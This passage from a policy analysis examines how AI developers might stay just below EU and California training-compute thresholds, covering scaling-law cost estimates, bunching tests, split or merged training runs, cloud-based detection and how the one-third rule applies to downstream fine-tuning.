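Another bank behavior probably carries over. Banks that had slowed their growth near $10 billion in assets tended to speed up as they crossed that threshold, because most of the cost of being above it was fixed. A developer that has decided to cross 10^25 has a similar reason to go well past it, since no further EU duties begin at a higher threshold. Researchers should therefore look for a gap with few models just above the threshold as well as a cluster of models just below it.

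### How much worse is the smaller model?

A developer that stops short of the line gives up some quality. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much with a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's errors to its training compute:

test loss ∝ C^−0.15

Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. It is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is the compute. Using 10% less compute multiplies the loss by 0.9^−0.15 ≈ 1.016, an increase of 1.6%. Using a tenth of the compute multiplies it by 10^0.15 ≈ 1.41, an increase of 41%.

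A model's test loss varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so Pistillo and Villalobos treat 2% as the smallest reliably detectable improvement. By their formula, a 2% improvement takes 14.4% more compute. A developer that had planned to use 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore stop at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the resulting test loss would be hard to tell apart from the planned model's.

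The formula is only a rough guide. Its exponent comes from the "Chinchilla" paper, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide compute between model size and data. The equation in that paper also has a floor of about 1.69, which no amount of compute removes, and the exponent applies only to the loss above this floor. For a model near 10^25 FLOP, the equation gives a total loss of about 1.85. If the loss above the floor grows by 41%, the total grows by only 3% or 4%.

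That makes stopping short look less damaging to the model, but small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. A developer can't work out from either percentage how much worse its model will be at writing code. The equation also describes only pre-training, and developers now get much of their progress from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that this has weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability.

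### The surcharge and the cost of compliance

One extra point on the G-SIB score could cost a bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets about €150 million a year. The published cost figures for AI developers are far smaller and much less reliable.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. That is 0.42% of the total investment of about €234 million, which would go mostly to chips and other hardware. Half of the compliance cost would pay five extra staff to test the model for four months, and the rest would cover outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. At 10^26 FLOP, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of a much larger investment.

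The Future Society wanted stricter rules and argued that developers could afford them. Its cost estimate was for a European Parliament draft that differs from the law legislators eventually adopted, and it left out the safety testing that developers were already doing.

Other estimates are also low, although they cover different duties. The US Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule for developers of the largest models to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of the 15 companies it might have covered, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Industry groups called this much too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the hours in the role of compliance officers, and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's statistical office for the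 AI Act's high-risk systems, a separate category from general-purpose models. The office put the initial cost at about $600,000 and the yearly cost after that at about $100,000.

These figures mostly cover staff time and paperwork. A developer may worry more about a delayed release, the cost of protecting the model from theft, or a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. If so, €1 million is too low, possibly by a wide margin.

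### Who could stay below cheaply?

A developer that cuts back its training run also saves money on compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a run at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. If the developer chose the size of its run sensibly, it added compute until spending another euro would have brought in only about one more euro. The last few percent of the run are then worth little more than they cost, so the developer loses almost nothing by cutting them. A deeper cut also removes training that was worth much more than it cost.

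If we also assume that the model loses value in proportion to the rise in its test loss, the net cost of stopping short is:

Net cost = K × [(r^−0.15 − 1) ÷ 0.15 − (1 − r)]

K is the price of the planned run and r is the fraction of it that the developer keeps. The first term in the brackets is the value lost, and the second is the compute saved.

| Planned compute (FLOP) | Cut needed to get down to 10^25 | Rise in test loss | Net cost of the cut |
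|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 × 10^25 | 10% | 1.6% | €0.2 million |
| 1.25 × 10^25 | 20% | 3.4% | €1 million |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 33% | 6% | €4 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | 50% | 11% | €14 million |
| 10^26 | 90% | 41% | €555 million |

A developer would stay below the threshold to avoid €1 million of compliance costs only if it had planned to use no more than about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. If compliance cost €10 million, that limit would rise to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

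Cheaper compute also widens the range of planned runs that developers would shrink to stay below the threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 explainer on California's frontier AI law, estimates that a run at that law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, which implies less than $10 million for one at 10^25. If a run at 10^25 costs €8 million, compliance costs of €1 million would lead developers to shrink runs planned at up to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

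The amounts in euros are only illustrative, because outsiders don't know how a developer's revenue depends on test loss. If customers all want the best model, a small disadvantage could cost far more than the formula implies. But the net cost of stopping short of the threshold rises so steeply that, for any plausible cost of compliance, only developers within about a factor of two of the threshold gain by doing so.

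Models near 10^25 FLOP now come from smaller companies or are the second-tier models of large ones. Those near 10^26 FLOP may include some from young companies, but California's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up there has fewer duties to avoid by staying below the threshold. In the EU, staying below the threshold may not keep a model exempt for long, since the Commission can designate it anyway.

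### Do AI models already bunch below the thresholds?

A bunching test compares the number of models just below a threshold with the number expected there without the rule. Researchers sort models into narrow bands of training compute, each wider than the last by the same factor. They fit a smooth curve to the number of models in each band well away from the threshold, then use the curve to predict the numbers in the bands next to the threshold. If developers are limiting training compute to stay below the threshold, there will be more models than predicted just below it and fewer just above.

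A cluster could still have another cause, such as developers' preference for round numbers like 10^25. Researchers can check this by repeating the test on models from before the rule, on models not offered in the EU, and at a number such as 3 × 10^25, where no duties begin. The 70-bank study used the same logic.

Epoch AI has the most useful public data. Its mid-2025 list contains 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 are probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they are above it. The total has almost certainly grown since.

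Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and six of those are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25: two from Inflection and one each from Mistral, Huawei, Zhipu and Saudi Aramco. These six are just above the threshold, in a range that might be empty if most developers were avoiding it. However, the list was complete before the EU duties began to apply in August 2025, so at most it could show developers preparing for the rule.

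The list also cannot show a cluster below the threshold, because it contains only models that Epoch AI placed above it. Some well-known models fell slightly below it. Alibaba used about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, and Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 for Movie Gen, a video generator. But Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, in the same year, so avoiding the threshold can hardly have been a priority for the company.

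Even a complete list would contain few models near the line. Suppose that, without gaming, a model near 10^25 is equally likely to be just above or just below it. With six models between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25, there would have to be 15 in the matching band below, from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25, for the chance of such a lopsided split to fall under 5%. If only three or four developers had stopped short, the test would probably miss them.

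Errors in the estimates make this even harder. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models, labels an estimate "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of 30. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a "confident" estimate anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25. Errors this large would spread out a tight cluster just below the threshold until nobody could see it.

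When a developer discloses too little about a language model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and nearly twice the true figure, which is below it. For one of Meta's Llama 3 models, it gave 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24.

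These errors could hide the models that a bunching test is meant to detect. A model that performs unusually well for its compute looks as if it used more, so if a developer stayed under the threshold by training very efficiently, the method would tend to place its model above it.

Estimates of training compute near a threshold also depend on judgment. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 10^25 FLOP, the amount Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model.

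Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023 but had compute figures for only 44. The other 26 may differ from these, because a developer whose model is under a threshold only on a generous reading of the rules has good reason not to publish the model's compute. The EU's count is also broader than most published estimates, so a model listed at 9 × 10^24 in the database could be above the EU threshold.

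There is less evidence around the American threshold of 10^26. The first model that Epoch AI placed above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. That May, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Later in 2025, *SB 53 FAQs* said that OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have exceeded the threshold. Yet Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^25, and gave no figure for several of the company's other models. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still had the highest known training compute in Epoch AI's 2026 summary. Since the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year, that may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of larger runs.

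Public data therefore can't show whether developers bunch below either threshold. Widespread avoidance by the leading companies is unlikely, since they have gone far past 10^25 and some have passed 10^26. But a few smaller developers could be stopping just short of 10^25 without outsiders noticing.

The EU's AI Office may now be able to do better, since it may have obtained compute figures that outsiders lack through the requests for information that Mätzler describes. The EU guidelines allow a 30% error in those figures, which is much smaller than a factor of three but still larger than the 20% cut in the €30 million example. The list of systemic-risk models that the European Commission must publish will help less, because it will not include models that stayed below the threshold.

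### Compute is a cost that developers want to cut anyway

Even if better data showed a cluster just below 10^25, it would be hard to say why it was there. A size cutoff for banks works against their wish to grow. But AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, April 2024) that compute is a cost, which developers want to cut with or without a law. A threshold just gives them another reason to cut it.

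Ball cited a Cohere model, released about a year after the original GPT-4, that outperformed it with, by his figures, one-eighteenth as many parameters. He also pointed to American export controls, which were pushing Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. He concluded that regulators had two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold, smaller models would soon match the capabilities that had worried them and escape the rules. If they left it alone, it would eventually cover much of the industry. He wanted regulators to stop using compute to trigger regulation, though he was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

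Ball is right that developers have an incentive to reduce compute even without the law, and that incentive is probably larger than the one the threshold creates. A developer that finds a way to train an equally good model with 20% less compute saves €6 million on a €30 million run, six times the estimated cost of compliance. Developers can save this way at any scale, but only those near the threshold can avoid compliance costs by using slightly less compute.

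But developers have mostly used the compute they saved for more training. Compute for the leading models grew fivefold a year while these efficiency gains were arriving. When each unit of compute yields more capability, a larger run can become more attractive. Developers want to use less compute for a given level of capability, but not necessarily less in total, and in this respect they resemble Ball's growing banks more than he acknowledges.

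Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as a first filter, because testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be hardest on start-ups. A first filter can tolerate some models just below the line. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is nearly as risky as one trained with 10^25, whether or not its developer stayed below the threshold on purpose.

The ordinary wish to save money makes gaming much harder to prove. When a bank cuts its derivatives in December and restores them in January, the reporting date is an obvious explanation for the rebound. But a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can say that more training wasn't worth the money, and this may well be true.

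The developer's plans would be better evidence. If it reserved chips for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and then shortened the run on legal advice, its internal documents would probably show this, and the AI Office has the power to request documents from providers.

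## Can one training effort be split so that no part crosses the line?

A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might divide it into two efforts of 0.6 × 10^25 and count each separately, instead of cutting the total. Whether EU rules allow this depends mostly on what happens to the weights, the trained parameters that hold what a model has learned.

| What the developer does with two efforts of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Total under the EU rules |
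|---|---|
| Trains a model, then trains the same model further | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Trains two models and merges their weights into one | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Trains two models separately and runs them side by side in one product | Probably 0.6 × 10^25 each |

The totals for continued training and for merging follow fairly directly from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. The answer for side-by-side models is less certain, because the guidelines have no rule about them.

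### Training one model in stages

A developer can train a model for two months, save the weights, and load them later to continue training. The second stage builds on everything the model learned in the first, so the pause doesn't reduce the risk.

The Commission dealt with split training efforts by defining "model" broadly. According to paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run. All later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. Two stages of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP therefore add up to 1.2 × 10^25, even if a year passes between them. An earlier question-and-answer page from the Commission already treated stages of development as parts of one model.

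The compute total never resets, so a series of small updates can still take a model over the threshold. Suppose a provider releases a model at 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 0.1 × 10^25 every quarter. The total reaches exactly 10^25 after four quarters and passes the threshold in the fifth. A provider committed to this schedule knows in advance that it will cross, so it may have to notify the Commission well before the fifth quarter. Erben and colleagues think developers may move towards this kind of continuous updating. They suggest that providers should then have to notify the Commission when they commit to a training program that they expect to cross the threshold.

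A provider could argue that training after release falls outside recital 111 of the Act, which refers to methods that improve a model "prior to deployment". The argument is weak, because a provider that improves a model and then releases the new version did the work before deploying that version. But the EU's Court of Justice, not the Commission, has the final word on what the Act means.

Under the broad definition, a smaller or more efficient variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it is based on met the test, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

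### Merging and reusing weights

Developers can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other, it becomes 0.3 in the merged model. Each original may have had its own pre-training run, so paragraph 23 alone doesn't clearly make them one model. But under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, a provider that creates a model by combining weights has to include the compute that went into all the original models, which gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the example.

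Paragraph 121 also applies when a provider starts a new run from existing weights instead of random ones, so a provider can't reset the total by calling the second stage of training a new pre-training run.

Adding up the compute of merged models overstates what merging achieves because, as Erben and colleagues point out, capabilities don't grow in proportion. They also worry that a strict rule could discourage a useful technique, since some developers routinely merge parallel branches of a run. They still recommend adding the compute, but counting any shared part only once. If two models share a base that took 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP and each then gets 0.2 × 10^25 of further training, the merged model's total is 0.8 × 10^25.

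Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer uses existing models as the parts of a "mixture of experts", a larger model that activates only some of its parts for each token. They suggest counting only the part that took the most compute. Two experts of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 0.6 × 10^25, instead of the 1.2 × 10^25 counted under paragraph 121. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use their approach to hide compute, but see no sign that the practice would become common.

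The Commission's rule is the safer of the two. If adding up the compute of its parts makes a mediocre merged model look advanced, the provider can submit a rebuttal. If only the largest part counted, a developer could combine many models just below the threshold without having to notify anyone.

### Enlarging a small model

A developer can also train a small model, add untrained parameters to it and then train the larger model. The larger model improves faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute, depending on the technique.

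Pistillo and Villalobos describe two possible loopholes. In one, a developer trains a small model and then enlarges it, and each step uses less compute than the threshold but the two together exceed it. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that the word "cumulative" in the AI Act probably prevented this. Paragraph 121 of the guidelines supports their reading, since the enlarged model starts from existing weights.

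The other loophole is the saving itself. If enlargement saves a share s of the compute, a model enlarged with a total of C FLOP performs about as well as one trained from scratch with C ÷ (1 − s). An enlarged model with a total of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would then match the following models trained from scratch:

| Compute saved by enlarging | Equivalent compute from scratch (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
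| 50% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 76% | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower EU threshold for enlarged models, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. The higher figure assumes a compute saving of 50%. The largest saving they cite, 76%, would justify a threshold of 2.4 × 10^24, slightly above their cautious figure.

These savings may not carry over to models near the threshold. The 76% comes from an image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. Many of the experiments used models such as BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium, which are hundreds of times smaller than a 100-billion-parameter model. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

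The saving also depends on whether the small model's own compute counts. In one experiment, enlarging a small model to twice its size took 45% less compute than training the larger model from scratch, but this left out the small model's training because the developer already had it. A provider that has to count both may save nothing. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, training a model half the size on the same text takes half the compute, which is more than the 45% saved. The provider saves more when the small model takes very little compute to train. In another experiment, the small model took only 1% of the total compute, and the enlarged model needed about half as much as one trained from scratch.

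A special threshold would also treat similar models differently. A model trained from scratch with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be below the line, while an enlarged model with the same total would be above it, even if enlargement had helped little. Regulators would have to define enlargement and check which developers had used it. Until someone measures how much compute enlargement saves on large models, individual designation by the Commission looks like a better way to handle an unusually capable enlarged model.

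### Two models behind one product

Suppose a developer trains two models from scratch, each with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and builds a chatbot that sends programming questions to one and everything else to the other. Customers see one product, but the two models' weights stay separate.

The Act's text favors counting the models separately. Article 51 concerns the compute used to train a general-purpose AI model, and the Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are the products that contain them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing, explains that the law regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A chatbot that contains two models is a system. The European Commission treats AI agents the same way in its answers to common questions, where it says that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose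 model and is usually itself a system.

Under the guidelines, a provider keeps its duties for a model after building it into a system. But the guidelines don't require the provider to add up the compute of all the models in that system, and paragraph 121 covers only combined or reused weights. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting each model's compute separately, because choosing between two models' answers doesn't change either model's parameters.

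The models have to actually be separate, though. If one generates private synthetic data for the other, the compute used to do so counts towards the other's total. If a developer trains the two to work together, perhaps with a third component that passes information between them, the Commission could argue that the whole arrangement is one model, since it reads "model" broadly and decides case by case.

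The guidelines do not specify how to count compute when several versions come from the same pre-training run. Suppose the shared run takes 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer then trains three specialized versions with another 0.25 × 10^25 each. The developer has used 1.15 × 10^25 in all, but only 0.65 × 10^25 went into any one version. Paragraph 23 treats all of this work as development of a single model, which suggests using the higher figure. But the guidelines' general rule is to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and training one version does nothing for the others, which suggests using the lower one. Whether the provider has to notify the Commission depends on which figure is used.

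A developer that splits its compute between two unconnected models usually gets a weaker result than if it had trained a single model with all of it, since halving the compute raises test loss by an estimated 11%. Erben and colleagues also note that groups of models don't typically show abilities that none of their members has. If they are right, splitting lowers the risk along with each model's compute count, so it is not really gaming the threshold. Their argument seems reasonable for a chatbot that only picks which model should answer, but more doubtful for products in which several models plan, check and build on one another's work.

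The Commission can still designate either model. It can now also evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But designation under the Act applies to models, not products, so the Commission would have to show that at least one of the two has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Impact may be easier to show, since the number of users is one of the criteria and a popular chatbot gives both of its models many users.

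### Several companies, several clouds

Hiring another company to do half the training doesn't change the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if company A has company B develop a model on its behalf and then puts that model on the market, A is the provider and must count B's work. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The guidelines have a separate test for an unrelated company that further trains someone else's model.

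Bank supervisors aggregate more broadly. A G-SIB score covers the whole banking group, so a bank can't lower it by moving derivatives into a subsidiary. The EU compute rule combines the work on one model, wherever it was done, but doesn't add up everything a company trains. If it did, the two models behind the chatbot would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. So would 20 unrelated models of 0.06 × 10^25 each, even though none of them would be close to the most advanced. Group-wide totals suit banks because one subsidiary's losses can bring down the whole group, but training one model doesn't make an unrelated model more dangerous.

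Renting chips from several cloud suppliers doesn't change the total either. A provider that estimates compute from its hardware calculates the compute for each period of use and adds up the results. Splitting the work does make the total harder for others to check, because each supplier sees only its own part. Erben and colleagues identify this as a weakness of relying on cloud suppliers to verify training compute.

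### Could cloud suppliers detect a divided run?

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud suppliers could detect a divided run if they shared information. They did not test this. Their paper, presented at the AI conference AAAI, has no dataset of real workloads, no experiment and no error rates. It sets out a procedure and argues that the procedure would work under five assumptions:

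- Fewer than ten cloud suppliers can host the largest training runs.
- Suppliers can record how much computing each job uses and how much data it moves, without looking at the customer's code.
- Suppliers know who their customers are.
- Suppliers report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The procedure starts by sorting each customer's jobs. A job counts as training if the customer declares it to be, or if its total compute, its speed and the data traffic between its machines all exceed set levels. If only some of them do, the job counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the level for total compute at 10^24, to catch fairly small parts of a larger run.

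The next step is to add up the customer's possible training jobs. Successive jobs all count toward the total, even if nothing visibly connects them. Simultaneous jobs are added together only if they exchange a lot of data, because machines training one model together normally have to keep sharing updates. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it within three or four years, an inspector investigates the customer. Two successive jobs of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP would trigger an inspection under a threshold of 10^25.

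Seferis and Fist would rather inspect too many customers than miss a run, and they expect false alarms to be a small burden because few companies can afford frontier training. But if the speed test used the EU's lower threshold, it would flag many ordinary customers. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in three years takes about 10^17 FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform nearly 10^15 per second at its peak, so about 260 of them would be enough at 40% utilization. Many companies that use a few hundred chips have no plans to train a model of that size. Without error rates, nobody can say how many inspections the procedure would trigger or how many divided runs it would miss.

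Seferis and Fist compare the problem to cash deposits that people split to stay under a reporting limit. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add together deposits they know one person made on the same day. Two deposits of $6,000 then count as $12,000, whatever the money is for. But two training jobs of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP add up to 1.2 × 10^25 only if they contributed to the same model. A cloud supplier that sees only the amount of computing can't tell whether the second job continued the first or trained a different model from scratch. An inspector would need the developer's records to find out which weights the second job started from.

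Erben and colleagues suggest identity checks for large cloud customers, modeled on banking rules against money laundering. The checks could cover a customer's corporate structure and the people who ultimately own it. This would help because the procedure Seferis and Fist propose adds up jobs by customer, so two subsidiaries with separate accounts would look unrelated unless the suppliers or the central body knew they had the same owner.

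The main technical limit Seferis and Fist acknowledge is training that needs almost no communication between sites. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, researchers cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 500, but with only four groups of eight chips and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic in a frontier run. But if developers could train parts of a large model almost independently and combine them at the end, jobs running at the same time would no longer look connected. Paragraph 121 would still require the provider to add up the compute, but the regulator would depend on the provider to disclose it.

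Law and ownership may be bigger obstacles than the technology. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would need to get other governments to cooperate or enforce its law abroad. They suggest developers could instead volunteer their suppliers' records as proof of compliance. Those records would be less convincing if the developer and the cloud supplier belonged to the same company.

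## Does fine-tuning and other later training count?

Developers keep training a model after pre-training ends. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and many now use reinforcement learning as well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. When developers use this to teach a model to work through hard problems step by step, they call it reasoning training.

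EU rules count fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold if the model's original provider does it, but compute used by an unrelated company may not count towards anyone's total.

### Later training used to be a rounding error

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 post by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that fine-tuning usually used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

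Reasoning training takes more compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that reasoning training for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the share was about a fifth. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute catches up in four to seven months. Its growth then has to slow, because no developer can increase its whole compute budget tenfold every few months.

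Nobody outside the leading companies knows how far this has gone. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have published details of how it divided its compute.

### What the original provider has to count

For reinforcement learning, the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token underestimates the compute. The model must generate each attempt before learning from it, which takes another two operations per parameter per token. The European Commission's guidelines don't mention these attempts by name, but the compute used to generate them probably counts under the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities, even if the provider discards the attempts.

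The 100-billion-parameter model that has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP has 10^24 left below the threshold. At eight operations per parameter per token, reinforcement learning on 1.25 trillion tokens would use up that margin. If the provider discards three of every four attempts, each token it keeps requires 14 operations per parameter, and the margin would be used up after about 0.7 trillion kept tokens.

The guidelines leave out the compute used to train a reward model, the second model that scores the main model's attempts. Epoch AI considers this a serious omission, because the quality of the scores determines how much the main model learns. A provider can therefore improve its model by using more compute to train the reward model without adding to its counted total. The compute used to run the reward model isn't on the list of exemptions, so it probably counts under the general rule.

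### The one-third rule for other companies

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a limit of one third comes to about 5 trillion more, whatever the model's size.

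Someone who modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. If they can't estimate it either, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP.

| Original model | Limit if the modifier knows the compute | Limit if it doesn't |
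|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback is far stricter in all three cases, and about 90 times stricter in the first. A modifier that wants to avoid becoming a provider therefore has good reason to come up with an estimate, preferably a high one.

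It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The guidelines suggest that whoever controls the weights may count as the modifier, which in these cases would usually be the original provider. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, in a later set of answers, also considers who has operational control of the resulting system.

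A modifier that exceeds the limit on an ordinary model has the fairly light duties of documenting its own changes, publishing a summary of the new training data and applying a copyright policy to that data. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties that apply to such models. When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to reach the limit.

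It may have reissued them since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates guidelines on this subject to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The dates may be mistakes, but a company relying on the one-third rule should check the current text.

### A gap just below the threshold

Suppose company A trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and company B, which has no connection to A, trains it further with 0.29 × 10^25, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25. B used less than a third of A's compute, so by the Commission's indicator B is not a provider. B wasn't acting on A's behalf, so A doesn't have to count B's training, and neither company has to notify the Commission.

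If B had added 0.31 × 10^25 FLOP instead, it would have become the provider of the modified model and would have had to include A's compute, since the guidelines count the training behind any weights a provider starts from. The total of 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP would have made it a systemic-risk model. When the original model used between 0.75 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier can push the combined compute over the threshold without becoming a provider.

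The AI Office proposed a rule for this case in its 2025 draft guidelines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, anyone who modified an ordinary model would have become a provider if the original compute and their own together exceeded the systemic-risk threshold. The final guidelines don't include this rule. It had a serious flaw, because a small company that added 1% to the compute of a model trained with 0.995 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken on the duties of a frontier developer.

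### Three modifiers in a row

The gap widens when several companies modify a model one after another. Suppose company A trains a model with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and companies B, C and D each add just under a third of the compute already used for the version they receive.

| Company | Compute added (FLOP) | Total so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 × 10^25 | 0.60 × 10^25 |
| B | 0.20 × 10^25 | 0.80 × 10^25 |
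| C | 0.27 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| D | 0.36 × 10^25 | 1.42 × 10^25 |

Each step multiplies the total by almost 4/3, so after three steps it is nearly (4/3)^3 ≈ 2.4 times the original. The model passes the EU threshold when C trains it, but no company has exceeded its own limit.

This assumes that the "original model" is the version each company received. If it always means A's model, each modifier can add only 0.2 × 10^25, so the three together double the compute. The total would still reach almost 1.2 × 10^25.

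The guidelines contain no rule for adding up the work of successive, independent modifiers. The Commission could still act, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. It could argue that C's version, which is over the threshold, meets that test. If it designated the model for its capabilities instead, it would still first have to establish who the provider is, since the duties fall on the provider. A court might also read the word "cumulative" in Article 51 as covering everyone's training. None of these outcomes is certain, but a company can't rule them out.

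The chain isn't very attractive as a deliberate scheme. At €30 million for 10^25 FLOP, B, C and D would spend about €25 million between them, and if they coordinated with A, the Commission could say that they were training the model on A's behalf. The chain is more likely to happen by accident, when companies keep improving an openly released model for their own reasons.

### California, then and now

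California's current law counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 operations by leaving reasoning training out of its count. But the law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used that much compute on the model, or intends to. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with less compute than that is therefore not covered, and several companies could each modify a model in turn, bringing its total above 10^26, without any of them becoming a frontier developer.

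SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, instead set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model created by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but only 6% for one trained with 5 × 10^26.

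Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model was already covered. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, without being covered.

### Where the 15% proposal comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a rule to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning. They wrote it for President Biden's revoked executive order, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the compute threshold. Under the rule, fine-tuning compute would count only if it exceeded 15% of the compute used to train the model. Several small rounds would be added together, so a developer couldn't avoid the 15% limit by dividing the work.

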